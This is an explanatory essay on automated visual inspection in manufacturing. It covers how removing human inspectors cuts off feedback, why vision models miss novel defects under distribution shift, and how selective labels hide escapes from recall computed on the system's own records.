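# Detecting rare failures after humans are removed from the feedback loop

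## What human inspectors feed back to an automated system

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to find defects in manufactured goods. Many people still do this work by eye. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality Control Inspectors* page, updated in August 2026, lists 602,000 inspectors in the United States in 2025. As inspectors sort good items from bad, they produce the records that engineers use to build and correct inspection software. They also mention problems that nobody asked them to look for. When a manufacturer automates inspection, the software takes over the sorting, but the records and the unprompted reports may stop. The factory can then have trouble noticing new kinds of defects. How much trouble depends mostly on which items people still look at.

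### An inspection line

Circuit boards are a convenient example because the inspection setup is common and well documented. A machine solders small components onto each board, and a camera station photographs the result. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes how software turns the pictures into measurements, such as how far a component has shifted or rotated, and how a test engineer sets the range of acceptable values. Boards within that range go on to the next production step, and the rest go to a manual inspection station, where an operator decides whether the fault is real.

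Many newer systems use a model, software that engineers fit to example images. The model scores each item, and the system flags every item that scores above a chosen threshold. Flagged items drop into a reject bin, and a person stationed beside it looks through them. The system passes everything else.

Such a system can make two kinds of error. An escape is a defective item that the system passed, and a false reject is a good item that it flagged. (Pfab and Rothering use the trade terms "slip" and "false call".) Recall is the share of all defective items that the system flags. Calculating it requires knowing which items really were defective. That knowledge comes from labels, which are recorded judgements of whether an item is defective and in what way. Labels count as ground truth when their source is independent of the system and reliable enough to score it.

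*Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (Rao, Heidary and Williams, 2023) uses nine days of records from a real line of this kind, covering 15,387 boards and nearly 6 million solder pins. The camera machine flagged roughly 0.4 percent of the pins. One operator checked each flagged pin and marked about 4 percent of them bad, though this figure is rough because the paper is inconsistent about which stage it belongs to. A second operator examined the bad ones under a microscope and confirmed about four in five. The pins that the machine did not flag, about 99.6 percent of the total, have no human label.

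### Four kinds of feedback

The operators on that line provide the most visible kind of feedback when they decide what to do with flagged items. An operator looks at a flagged board and sends it to repair, to scrap or back to the line. The decision need not affect anything beyond that board.

Labels for retraining are inspectors' judgements in a form that engineers can use to correct the model. Factories do not get these labels automatically. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes plants where quality engineers see the model's errors every day but have no way to enter what they know, because only machine-learning engineers can retrain it. In regulated manufacturing, a single correction can take weeks or months. Other systems collect labels during the inspector's normal work. Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, including some at Los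 Alamos National Laboratory, built one in which the inspector accepts, rejects or redraws each region the software suggests (*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, 2026).

*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) gives some evidence of how much the extra labels help. It describes a system that inspects microscope images of silicon sensors for a particle detector at CERN. After putting the system into service, the researchers retrained one of its models with 2.1 times as many examples of anomalies as before. On a separate test set of 136 defective and 754 normal images, recall rose from 94.9 to 96.3 percent. The model missed five defective images instead of seven, which is too small a change to rely on. The drop in false rejects, from about 113 to about 92, is more convincing.

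An anomaly report is a person's unprompted report that something looks wrong, even if the problem fits no existing category. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes inspectors who check materials by sight, sound or feel, notify supervisors of defects, and help correct the production problems that caused them. A camera supplies only what someone designed it to record. Klein (2026), in *Automated Visual Inspection*, adds that much of what inspectors know isn't written in any manual. Klein's company sells inspection software, but the example of asphalt shingles is a good one. An irregular patch on a shingle can be ordinary texture or a sign that the shingle is losing its granules, and an experienced inspector can tell which from the surrounding pattern and from what is happening in production.

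Inspectors' anomaly reports matter for more than the part being inspected. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026), a study of printing defects on electric shavers, points out that each category of defect has a different cause upstream. An unfamiliar mark may therefore be the first sign of an unfamiliar fault in the process. The evidence for the value of these reports is mostly descriptive like this, and the reports themselves are informal and hard to count.

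The last kind of feedback comes from defects discovered later, when a part does not fit at assembly, a product fails a functional test, or a customer sends it back. By then, defects are expensive to fix. Rao and colleagues cite a 1997 estimate that reworking a defective board costs ten times as much after the soldering oven as just after the solder paste goes on, and fifty times as much after electrical testing. Later stages also reveal only the defects that interfere with something, so an electrical test will not catch a scratched cover.

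Of the four kinds of feedback, only discoveries made later routinely involve items the system passed. Decisions on flagged items never cover passed items, and anomaly reports and labels for retraining can cover them only if the factory still has people inspect some of those items.

### Degrees of removal

Factories can withdraw people from inspection to different degrees, and the degrees differ in what a person is in a position to find.

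| What people check | Items they see | Can they find an escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | All items, flagged and passed | Yes, if they notice the defect |
| Flagged items only | The contents of the reject bin | No |
| A sample of all items | A small share of flagged and passed items | Yes, if the sample happens to include it |
| Nothing | None | No; that is left to assembly, later tests and customers |

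Checking flagged items cannot find escapes, however skilled or careful the operator is, because an escape is a defective item that the system passed and the reject station receives only items that it flagged. The operator may notice an odd defect in the bin and suspect that similar parts have gone through. That suspicion is worth reporting, but the operator cannot produce one of those parts or say how many there are. A factory that stopped checking its reject bin and checked a small random sample instead might need fewer people and learn more about its escapes.

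*Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends that inspectors in carpet mills judge and label the cases the system flags, instead of scanning every metre of carpet. The paper presents this as redeployment, which is accurate for the staff. The mill still gets labels, but only for flagged cases, because inspectors no longer scan the carpet that the system passes.

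Pfab and Rothering study adding a second model between the camera machine and the operator in circuit board inspection. They aim to cut the number of good boards reaching the operator by at least 40 percent while wrongly passing at most 1 percent of the defective ones. Both figures cover only boards that the camera machine has flagged, so they exclude defective boards that it passed.

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Silverline, a maker of kitchen appliances in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera over each cooker hood, the software marks suspicious regions on a screen, and the operator accepts or rejects the hood. The station went from three operators to one, the time per hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at the hood 82 percent fewer times. The defect model's results matched ground-truth inspections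 about 85 percent of the time. The team considered this good enough for a pilot because the operator verifies every flagged region.

That argument covers false rejects, which made up most of the errors, but not scratches that the software failed to mark, because the operator now has little reason to look at the rest of the hood. A person still formally decides on every hood, but the station has mostly moved to flagged-only checking. Silverline still runs electrical tests on each hood, which would catch a wiring fault.

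In the CERN team's system, the inspector sees every flagged image plus 10 percent of those the system classed as normal, partly because people who see only flagged images tend to approve every flag. To evaluate the system, the team labelled all 5,030 images from fifteen sensor scans and found 12 defective images that the system had passed, two of which showed a new kind of anomaly. A 10 percent sample would have contained about one of those 12 on average.

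*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (2017), by See, Drury and colleagues, argues that automation changes the human role more than it eliminates it. The inspector who used to search for defects now supervises a machine and perhaps makes spot checks. How much feedback the system still gets from people then depends on those spot checks.

### The compressor test

A project by Landing AI, a machine-learning company led by Andrew Ng, is an example of a working feedback loop in which people still check everything. The customer made refrigeration compressors and tested each one for leaks by filling it with air and lowering it into water while an inspector watched for bubbles. Bibireata (2020), one of the company's engineers, describes the manual test as repetitive and inconsistent in *How AI is Improving Leak Detection in Manufacturing*. This is plausible, since See and colleagues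 put typical human error rates in complex inspection at 20 to 30 percent.

Landing AI aimed a camera at the tank and used a model to detect bubbles. A second model read the indicator lights that showed where the inspector was sending each compressor, so the system recorded the inspector's decision without adding to the inspector's work. Software then compared that decision with the first model's result and, when they differed, sent the video to an off-site expert. If the expert ruled against the model, cases with familiar kinds of bubbles went into the training set, and unfamiliar cases, such as an oddly shaped bubble, went into a test set. The system retrained the model every week and ran each new version alongside the old one before making the switch.

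After two months the team looked at 50,000 cases in which the model had high confidence. The model's answer differed from that of human experts in five cases, and the model was right in four of those. In 3 percent of cases the model's confidence was too low for an automated decision, and those cases went to people.

These results are good, but the task was narrow, with one visible symptom. The loop worked because the inspector judged every compressor, including those the model would have passed. If the model missed a leak and the inspector caught it, the disagreement went to the expert, whose ruling became a label. A leak that both missed would have counted as agreement, and the expert would never have seen the video.

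The company's own plan for such systems eventually removes inspectors from most of these comparisons. *How AI vision systems can succeed with human input* (Bibireata, 2021) describes three steps. First, people make all the decisions while the model runs alongside them. Next, the model proposes and people decide. Finally, the model decides the cases in which it is confident, people decide the difficult ones, and one expert might supervise ten production lines. At that last step, no inspector independently judges the confident cases. Unless the factory keeps checking a sample of them, it cannot repeat the comparison over 50,000 cases and would be relying on the old result.

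### How far replacement has gone

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 617,200 inspector jobs in the United States in 2035, a rise of 3 percent, which is about the average for all occupations. But it expects automation to reduce demand for some inspectors, as did an earlier Bureau article with projections for 2016 to 2026. The total may not reflect changes in the work, since it includes inspectors who now monitor automated systems, review their output and make random product checks.

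The Census Bureau (2025) found that US firms adopting AI, robotics and similar technologies most often reported no change in worker numbers between 2020 and 2022. For robotics, 9.5 percent of firms reported more workers and 8.1 percent fewer, a difference that is not statistically significant. These figures are already old and cover all sectors and kinds of job. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* calls adoption in the European Union modest and highly fragmented, but lists quality control among the more mature uses. The shaver study, from August 2026, still describes the final check on production lines as often manual.

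Industry surveys give higher numbers. In one commissioned by the company Octave in early 2026, 47 percent of 2,263 managers at manufacturing firms said their firm used AI in quality processes, up from 33 percent a year earlier, according to Quality Digest. "Quality processes" could include many uses of AI besides replacing inspectors with cameras.

Partial removal of human inspectors is clearly happening, but any figure for its extent in 2025 or 2026 would be a guess. Silverline provides a before-and-after count for only one station, and no official source records the number of lines where people check only flagged items or check nothing.

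### A line that makes a million parts

In a hypothetical example, a production line makes 1,000,000 parts a year, of which 1,000 have defects of known kinds. The system flags 980 of these, along with 2,000 good parts. Then a new type of defect appears, one absent from the data engineers used to build and test the system. It affects 50 of the parts, and the system flags 5 of those 50.

| | Parts | Flagged | Passed |
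|---|---|---|---|
| Known defects | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
| New defect type | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Good parts | 998,950 | 2,000 | 996,950 |
| All parts | 1,000,000 | 2,985 | 997,015 |

If people check only flagged parts, the operator at the reject bin handles 2,985 parts over the year, five of which have the new defect. An attentive operator might notice and report those five. The other 45 parts with the defect leave the line among the 997,015 that pass, which no inspector looks at.

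## How a vision system misses a defect it has not met

On the hypothetical line, the system passed 45 of the 50 parts with the new defect, and it could have done so without any malfunction. Inspection software compares each image with material engineers supplied in advance, usually labelled examples of defects or pictures of good parts. It misses a new defect when the comparison does not measure whatever makes the part defective.

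### Kinds of miss

Engineers can name some rare defects but have few examples of them. *Kaputt* (2025), a retail-item dataset that researchers built with Amazon's operations staff, covers seven defect types, and spillage is one of the rarer ones. Some spills are hard to find because the item looks intact and the liquid shows only on the tray beneath it. More labelled examples of spills would probably help a vision system detect them.

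More examples of known defect types may be no help in detecting a new one. In *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, Ding, Pang and Shen (2022) give the example of leather, where a colour stain has little in common with a fold or a cut. A faint stain on leather whose colour already varies is even harder to detect, because it looks unlike the known defects and quite similar to good leather.

Images can change while the quality of the parts stays the same, as when a lamp ages, somebody moves the camera, or a supplier delivers material with a different sheen. These are distribution shifts, which are differences between the data a system learned from and the data it now receives. New defect types are distribution shifts too, but most research on the subject concerns harmless changes like the first three. A batch of material that is slightly darker than usual is hard to judge, because the colour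 may not matter or may mean that the supplier got the mixture wrong, and nobody can tell which from an image alone.

In a logical defect, every part looks right but the arrangement is wrong. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), a survey of anomaly detection, describes the MVTec LOCO AD dataset, which separates such defects from physical damage like scratches and dents. Its logical anomalies include objects that are missing or in the wrong place. For example, a kit that should contain one long screw and one short screw might contain two long ones. Both screws are flawless, so an inspector would need to know the packing list to spot the error.

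The sensor may also fail to register the defect. The camera used for *Kaputt* points straight down, so a hole in the underside of a box does not appear in the image. Three people labelled each picture, and defects that the camera could not capture were among the main causes of their mistakes. Neither better software nor a more careful person could find the hole from that picture, but an inspector holding the box could turn it over. A scratch may also be visible only from some angles or under some lighting. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) uses pictures of 20 objects, taken from 12 viewpoints under 10 lighting arrangements. Few production lines could photograph every part in all 120 combinations.

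### A classifier that learns listed defects

A supervised classifier learns from images of good and defective items that people have labelled. A neural network turns each image into features, a long list of numbers describing what is in it, and uses them to compute a score for each defect type in the training labels or a single score for "defective". During training, software compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. On the production line, the system flags an item when a score passes the threshold.

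This kind of training strengthens the features that separate the listed defects from good items. For cuts and folds in leather, those might be long dark edges. A stain has no such edges, so it can get a low score on every listed type and pass as good. The system might still flag the stain if it happens to share some feature with a cut.

*Kaputt* shows how well the design can work with plenty of labels. The dataset has 100,267 labelled images, of which 29,316 show defects. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of good items, the best classifier found 59 percent of the defective ones. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the most common measure in this field, was 94.3 percent. This is the chance that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would get 50 percent and a perfect detector would get 100.

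The researchers then reduced the share of defective images in the training set to 1 percent, which is closer to real conditions, and the AUROC fell to 74.4. The system was worse at detecting known defects when it had few examples of them to learn from.

No product appeared in both the training and the test images, so the test shows that the classifier can handle unfamiliar products. But both sets used the same seven defect types, so an AUROC of 94 percent is weak evidence of how well the classifier would do on an eighth type.

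### An anomaly detector that stores normal patches

Anomaly detectors don't need a list of defects. Engineers supply only pictures of good items, and the system flags anything that differs enough from them. PatchCore, published in 2022, is a well-known example. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how PatchCore works.

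PatchCore starts with a network already trained on general photographs. The network turns each small patch of a picture of a good item into a list of numbers, called features. Keeping the features of every patch would take too much memory, so PatchCore stores a selection, called a memory bank. It chooses the selection to keep the largest distance between any patch's features and the nearest stored features small.

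When a new image arrives, the system computes features for its patches in the same way. It finds the nearest stored patch for each one and measures the distance. The image's anomaly score, s, is the largest of these distances:

s = max over patches p of ( min over stored patches m of ‖z_p − m‖ )

Here z_p is the list of numbers for patch p, and ‖z_p − m‖ is its distance from the stored patch m. The image's score s is the score of its most abnormal patch, and the system flags the image if s is above the threshold.

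The stain is now more likely to be caught, because a stained patch only has to lie far from every stored patch, whether or not it resembles a known defect. The method can still miss defects whose patches lie close to stored ones. The formula doesn't use a patch's position in the image, so in the kit with two long screws, each patch of the extra screw has a close neighbour in the memory bank and the kit can score as normal. A kit with a missing part can also score as normal if the empty spot looks like ordinary background. But patch features include some information about their surroundings, so a gross error of arrangement may still raise the score.

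A small defect may also change the features too little to be detected. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, tested a newer anomaly detector that tries to reconstruct an image's features from the normal patterns in the same image, and gives high scores where the reconstruction fails. They used MVTec AD, the field's standard test set, which covers 15 products and materials, and set a threshold two standard deviations above the average score of the good test images. Of the 250 images with the smallest defects, 63.6 percent scored above it. The rest would have been escapes, even though the detector's AUROC on this test set is 99.7 percent. Scores rose with defect size, though this may be partly because the products with small defects are harder to inspect.

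### Raising the threshold after a lighting change

A threshold must be higher than the scores of nearly all good parts. When a harmless change raises those scores, the system starts rejecting good parts, and engineers naturally respond by raising the threshold until the rejections stop. In the invented scores below, an engineer raised the threshold from 30 to 42 after a new lamp was installed.

| Part | Score, old lamp | Score, new lamp | New lamp, threshold 30 | New lamp, threshold 42 |
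|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical good part | 20 | 32 | Flagged | Passed |
| Good part with an unusually high score | 29 | 41 | Flagged | Passed |
| Part with a faint stain | 34 | 38 | Flagged | Passed |
| Part with a deep scratch | 60 | 66 | Flagged | Flagged |

A threshold of 30 separated the good parts from the defective ones under the old lamp, but no threshold can do so under the new lamp because the stained part now scores lower than one of the good parts. The engineer's change stops the system from rejecting the good parts, but it also makes the system accept the stained part, although nobody decided to accept stains.

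This happens because the scores rose unevenly. If the new lamp had added 12 to every score, the stained part would have scored 46 and the higher threshold would have caught it. Liao and colleagues report that a distribution shift raises scores overall, but by different amounts for different patches. Each score is the distance to the nearest stored patch, and new light can move a patch away from one neighbour and towards another. Glare on a good part can therefore score higher than a faint stain.

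AUROC is useful for measuring the damage from a lighting change because it depends only on the order of the scores. Moving the threshold does not change it, and neither does raising every score by the same amount. If AUROC falls after a lighting change, no new threshold can recover the loss. However, AUROC does not count the many false rejects that occur before someone adjusts the threshold. An alarm can detect that scores have risen, but the rise alone does not show whether the lamp or the parts changed.

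### Tests under changed conditions

Liao and colleagues measured the loss by training detectors on clean images and testing them on altered ones. They used MVTec AD and Real-IAD, a newer dataset covering 30 kinds of object. They added noise, blurred the images, or changed the brightness or contrast, each at the strongest of five levels. They also tested their own correction, RoDA, which adjusts PatchCore's network using unlabelled images from the new conditions. The table gives AUROC in percent.

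| Test images | PatchCore, MVTec AD | RoDA, MVTec AD | PatchCore, Real-IAD | RoDA, Real-IAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.81 | 98.81 | 90.35 | 90.35 |
| Noise | 80.23 | 87.92 | 60.27 | 72.48 |
| Blur | 91.22 | 96.56 | 76.75 | 80.11 |
| Brightness | 91.91 | 96.44 | 62.60 | 71.17 |
| Contrast | 60.89 | 84.45 | 49.65 | 60.22 |
| Average of the four changes | 81.06 | 91.34 | 62.32 | 71.00 |

Changing the contrast did the most harm. It makes defects harder to see, so they can escape detection even if the threshold stays the same. On Real-IAD, it reduced PatchCore's performance to chance. But these are severe artificial changes, and a factory that maintains its lamps and cameras may never see anything as bad. Noise caused smaller losses at lower levels.

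RoDA recovered more than half of the average loss on MVTec AD and a little under a third on Real-IAD. It pulls the features of the new images towards the memory bank. This is risky because the new images may include defects, and pulling those towards the bank makes them look normal. In one batch with 376 defective patches, the basic version matched 176 of them to stored normal patches. Adding rotated and otherwise varied copies of the new images reduced that to 61.

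Real changes in conditions can also make detection much worse. AeBAD-S is a set of photographs of aero-engine blades, with 521 images of good blades for training. Some of its 1,639 test images keep the original conditions, and others have a different background, lighting or viewpoint. *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 68.5 percent for PatchCore on AeBAD-S. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured result of 64.1 and cites an earlier one of 71.0, compared with 99.1 on MVTec AD.

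Not all of that gap comes from changed conditions. Han and colleagues point out that the test sets also differ in their objects and defects. The detector in *NFAD* scored 90.6 percent on blades under the original conditions and 95.6 percent with a new background, so changed images are not always harder.

### Harder test sets

The near-perfect scores on MVTec AD are less reassuring than they look. Only 467 of its 1,725 test images are defect-free, or about 31 per product. The hypothetical line rejects 0.2 percent of its good parts, and 31 images are too few to measure a rate that low.

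*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading detectors also differ by less than a percentage point on the older test sets. It introduces a replacement with eight scenarios and more than 8,000 images. *SuperAD* (2025), a paper on a detector built for the new dataset, describes some of the difficulties: liquid in a vial bends the light, sheet metal reflects like a mirror, and walnuts and wall plugs lie in overlapping heaps. MVTec, the company that publishes the dataset, keeps the correct answers for some of the test images private, so developers must submit their results to its server for scoring.

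The main metric for MVTec AD 2 is AU-PRO (area under the per-region overlap curve), which measures how well a detector locates defects. At a given threshold, the detector marks some share of the pixels in each defective region. Averaging these shares across regions gives a small scratch the same weight as a large dent. As the threshold falls, the average rises, but the detector also wrongly marks more good pixels. AU-PRO is the area under the curve that plots this average against the share of good pixels wrongly marked, up to a fixed limit on that share. Researchers scale the area so that a perfect score is 100 percent.

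When the dataset came out, Heckler-Kram and colleagues found that every method they tested averaged below 60 percent. Mainstream methods scored below 30 percent in two scenarios, cans and rice, according to *SuperAD*. By 2026, the best detector in tests by Han and colleagues reached 61.3 percent, or 69.3 percent after a correction that uses a few good images from the new conditions. Both figures allow up to 30 percent of good pixels to be wrongly marked as defective.

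A stricter limit of 5 percent, which suits industrial inspection better, gives much lower scores. Liang and Osorio Rivera obtained 37.1 percent with INP-Former on test images whose labels are private, and they cite 41.9 percent for PatchCore, which used larger images. INP-Former's whole-image AUROC was 99.7 percent on MVTec AD but 63.4 percent on the public part of MVTec AD 2.

Changed lighting explains only part of this, and most of the difficulty seems to come from the objects and the defects. The dataset includes each scene under at least four lighting conditions, but two versions of INP-Former had AUROCs of only 68 to 70 percent even in regular light. Underexposure lowered these scores by 3 to 4 points, and overexposure did not lower them. These differences are noisy, since each comparison had only 4 to 12 good images per product. On the test images whose correct answers are private,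 mixed lighting lowered AU-PRO by 3 to 15 points, depending on the detector.

*Kaputt* is difficult because its 48,376 different products lie in random positions, with at most three reference pictures for each. PatchCore's AUROC was 54.7 percent, and at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of good items, it found about 2 percent of the defective ones. The researchers examined 50 good items that it wrongly flagged and attributed 42 of these errors to differences from the reference pictures, such as a new position or new packaging. Of 50 defective items that it missed, 40 had subtle defects.

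The paper's abstract states that leading anomaly detectors do not surpass 56.96 percent AUROC, but that figure is the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model for images and text, which the researchers gave five example defects. The model dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do. One version of PatchCore scored higher, at 60.1 percent, but its network had been trained on the dataset's labelled defects. PatchCore would probably do far better on a production line that makes one part in a fixed position, which is a much easier setting than a warehouse.

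### Whether known defects help with unknown ones

Most factories have some examples of defects, and these may help a system find other types. In open-set anomaly detection, a system learns from many good items and a few known defects, then has to find types of defect that were not in its training data.

Ding and colleagues ran two versions of the test with their model, DRA. In the first, they drew ten training defects at random from all the types in a dataset. In the second, all ten came from one type, and the defects in the test images were all of other types. On AITEX, a woven-fabric dataset, the AUROC fell from 89.3 percent in the first version to 73.3 percent in the second. On carpet it fell only from 94.0 to 93.5 percent, and on images of the digestive tract it rose slightly. The effect of unseen types therefore varied widely between datasets. Unseen types may not explain all of the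 difference, because the ten training defects were also less varied in the second version.

Training on known defects can even make a model worse at detecting other types. On carpet, three older models trained on ten defects of one type scored between 75.1 and 76.2 percent on the other types, while KDAD, a detector trained only on good carpet, scored 77.9 percent. On AITEX, however, KDAD scored only 58.0 percent, well below DRA, so training on known defects clearly helped there.

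Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to three-dimensional scans in *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*. They collected machined parts such as washers, pins and lock nuts from production lines and recorded the shape of each as about 90,000 points. The defects were bumps, hollows, scratches, scars and deformations, and each covered 1.2 percent of the points on average. For each kind of part, they treated some defect types as known and tested the system only on good parts and the remaining types.

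The detector keeps two memory banks, one for good parts and one for known and simulated defects. A point scores high if it is far from the first bank, and somewhat higher if it is also close to the second. With five known defect examples, the detector's average AUROC over 15 kinds of part was 84.4 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for the best older open-set method. This means that when a part with an unseen defect was compared with a good part, the defective part scored lower roughly one time in six.

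The detector scored 83.1 percent with only the bank of good parts. Adding the known and simulated defects raised the score by about one point. Using ten known examples instead of five did not help, and the average was 82.7 percent. Almost all of the detector's ability to find new defects came from the bank of good parts. A factory worried about new defects may therefore benefit more from a careful, current collection of good parts than from a larger collection of old defects.

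### What recent corrections recover and assume

That result favours anomaly detectors over classifiers for this purpose. Anomaly detectors need no defect labels, so a factory can set one up for a product with no recorded defects. Several methods from 2026 also recover part of the accuracy lost when conditions change.

NFAD, the method of Cao and colleagues, starts with images of good parts and alters their brightness, contrast, colour, shading or background. Each altered image shows the same part as its original, so any change in the features comes from the alteration. NFAD finds the 32 main directions of this change, out of a possible 768. During inspection, it measures how far each patch departs from normal, leaving out any departure along those directions. This correction raised the AUROC on AeBAD-S from 86.7 to 91.0 percent. The rest of NFAD's large lead over PatchCore comes from the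 newer detector it is built on. NFAD scored 99.0 percent on MVTec AD, so the correction did not spoil its performance on ordinary images.

The same study shows why this kind of correction cannot be complete. For defective patches on AeBAD-S, 42.0 percent of the squared departure from normal lay along the 32 directions. For normal patches the figure was 42.1 percent, while randomly chosen directions would have captured about 4 percent. Defects and harmless changes thus move the features in similar directions, and the correction discards evidence of both. It works because defective and normal patches lose nearly equal shares, so the defective ones still stand out. This holds on average for the defects in the test set, but a defect that closely resembles a lighting change, such as a coating that is too thin and slightly dull, could lose most of its evidence.

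NFAD also assumes that the artificial alterations resemble the changes that will occur in the factory. The alterations do not imitate changed viewpoints, where NFAD had its lowest score on AeBAD-S, 86.0 percent, but they do not imitate blur or noise either, and NFAD still improved results on images with those added. Knowing about a change in advance can matter. A rival method, GNL, scored higher than RoDA on images with altered contrast, and Liao and colleagues attributed the advantage to contrast adjustments in GNL's training.

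SPARC, the method of Han and colleagues, uses real images instead. It needs two to eight images from the new production lot that someone has verified as normal. At each position in the image, it finds the directions in which the features of these images differ. It then removes variation along those directions from the features of new images and, if the detector has a memory bank, from the stored features. SPARC raised the AUROC of seven detectors by an average of 13.8 points across MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S. PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7 to 83.6 percent on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1 to 66.3 percent on AeBAD-S. The effects were small and mixed on two test sets with no deliberate change in conditions.

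Another approach uses vision-language models, which link pictures with text, so a detector can compare an image with descriptions of damaged and intact objects without learning from the particular product. In the tests by Han and colleagues, two such detectors, WinCLIP and AnomalyCLIP, scored between 75 and 79 percent on AeBAD-S, well above PatchCore, but between 52 and 63 percent on MVTec AD 2, below PatchCore. In the *Kaputt* tests, CLIP sometimes seemed to treat text printed on an item as a sign of a defect. All of these models are several years old, and newer ones may do better.

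None of these corrections helps with a defect that the camera does not record. They also depend on someone knowing which images are normal. SPARC treats every difference among its eight verified images as harmless, so if the checker overlooked a faint stain in one of them, the correction may hide similar stains in the same place on later parts. Something similar happened in the *Kaputt* tests, where PatchCore missed some defects because the reference pictures, which the method assumes to be good, showed damaged items.

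Even for eight images, a person still has to do an inspector's job and examine parts from the new lot closely enough to confirm they are normal. Using images the system has already passed would save that work, but could put the new defect among the examples of normal parts.

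## Why missed defects leave no trace in the system's own records

An inspection system records each part's image and score, and whether it flagged the part. People who check parts add their labels to the same records, which engineers use to judge how well the system works. If people check only flagged parts, nobody labels the defective parts that the system didn't flag. The records can then be complete and free of errors and still contain no sign of a missed defect.

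### Recall computed from the records

People label only the parts that the system flags, so a defective part that the system passes, called an escape, never gets a label. Every part recorded as defective is therefore one that the system flagged, and recall computed from these records is 100 percent no matter how many defects the system misses.

On the hypothetical line that makes a million parts a year, the operator at the reject bin labels 985 parts defective and 2,000 good.

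| Measure | From the records | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all defects | 985 of 985 (100%) | 985 of 1,050 (93.8%) |
| Recall, known defects | 980 of 980 (100%) | 980 of 1,000 (98%) |
| Recall, new defect type | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Precision | 985 of 2,985 (33%) | 985 of 2,985 (33%) |

Precision is the share of flagged parts that are really defective. The records give it correctly because it depends only on flagged parts.

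An engineer would probably distrust a recall of exactly 100 percent. A more likely mistake is to keep quoting the recall measured before installation, perhaps 98 percent, because the records contain no evidence against it.

The records are consistent with almost any true recall. If all 997,015 passed parts are good, recall is 100 percent. If one passed part in 1,000 is defective, recall is about 50 percent. If all of them are defective, it is 985 out of 998,000, or about 0.1 percent. The lowest figure is implausible because customers would have complained, but complaints come from outside the records.

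The new defect adds five confirmed defects to the year's total, making 985 instead of 980. But if defects occur independently, a yearly count of this size varies by about 31 (the square root of 980) by chance, so five more would not stand out. Somebody at the reject bin would have to notice that those five look different. If the system had missed all 50, the records would be the same as in a year without the new defect.

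### Selective labels

The same gap exists wherever a decision determines which outcomes people see. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this gap. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. The released defendants are not a random sample, so their record is a poor guide to what the detained defendants would have done.

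D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a consultant to a company that made small loans. Repayment data showed whether a model was right to be stricter than the loan officers, but there were no repayment data for loans that the model would have approved and the officers had refused.

A factory that wants to replace its inspection model faces a similar problem. Engineers can run the new model on last year's images. If the new model would pass a part that the old one flagged, a label shows which was right. But if it would flag 500 parts that the old one passed, those parts have no labels, so they could all be escapes, all be false rejects, or be a mix. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that, in such comparisons, the range of possible answers is proportional to the share of cases in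 this unlabelled group. Checking the 500 parts would show which model is better, but it would not give the recall of either, because both models may have passed other defective parts.

Some remedies use differences between decision-makers. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues relies on lenient judges releasing defendants whom stricter judges would have held. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers* gives conditions under which such differences reveal a classifier's exact error rate, and limits on that rate when they do not. A factory could do something similar by running two lines with different thresholds. Parts that score between the thresholds would get labels on one of the lines, but parts that score below both would get none, so a new defect that scores like a good part would stay hidden.

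*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under two assumptions. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case gets a label is unrelated to its true outcome. The second, called strict overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. A fixed threshold meets the first assumption, because whether a part gets a label depends only on its image, but it violates the second, because parts below the threshold never get one.

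This also helps explain a warning in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when no hidden factor influenced the selection. Many such corrections give extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but below a fixed threshold there are no labelled cases to weight.

Learning theorists study a version of this problem called apple tasting, in which the only way to find out whether an apple is bad is to taste it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) formalizes this with a learner that receives the true label when it predicts 1. When it predicts 0, it receives nothing and records a star in its history. Parts that pass inspection are like the predictions of 0, because the system doesn't learn whether they were defective. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses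 an established remedy, which is to check a random few of the cases the learner would have skipped. On an inspection line, the equivalent is a random audit of passed parts.

### Verification bias and its correction

Medical researchers described this problem, which they call verification bias, decades before machine-learning researchers did. Doctors usually perform a biopsy only after an abnormal screening result, so a study that counts only patients with biopsies overstates the share of cancers the screening test finds.

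Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

| Screening result | Patients | Biopsies | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

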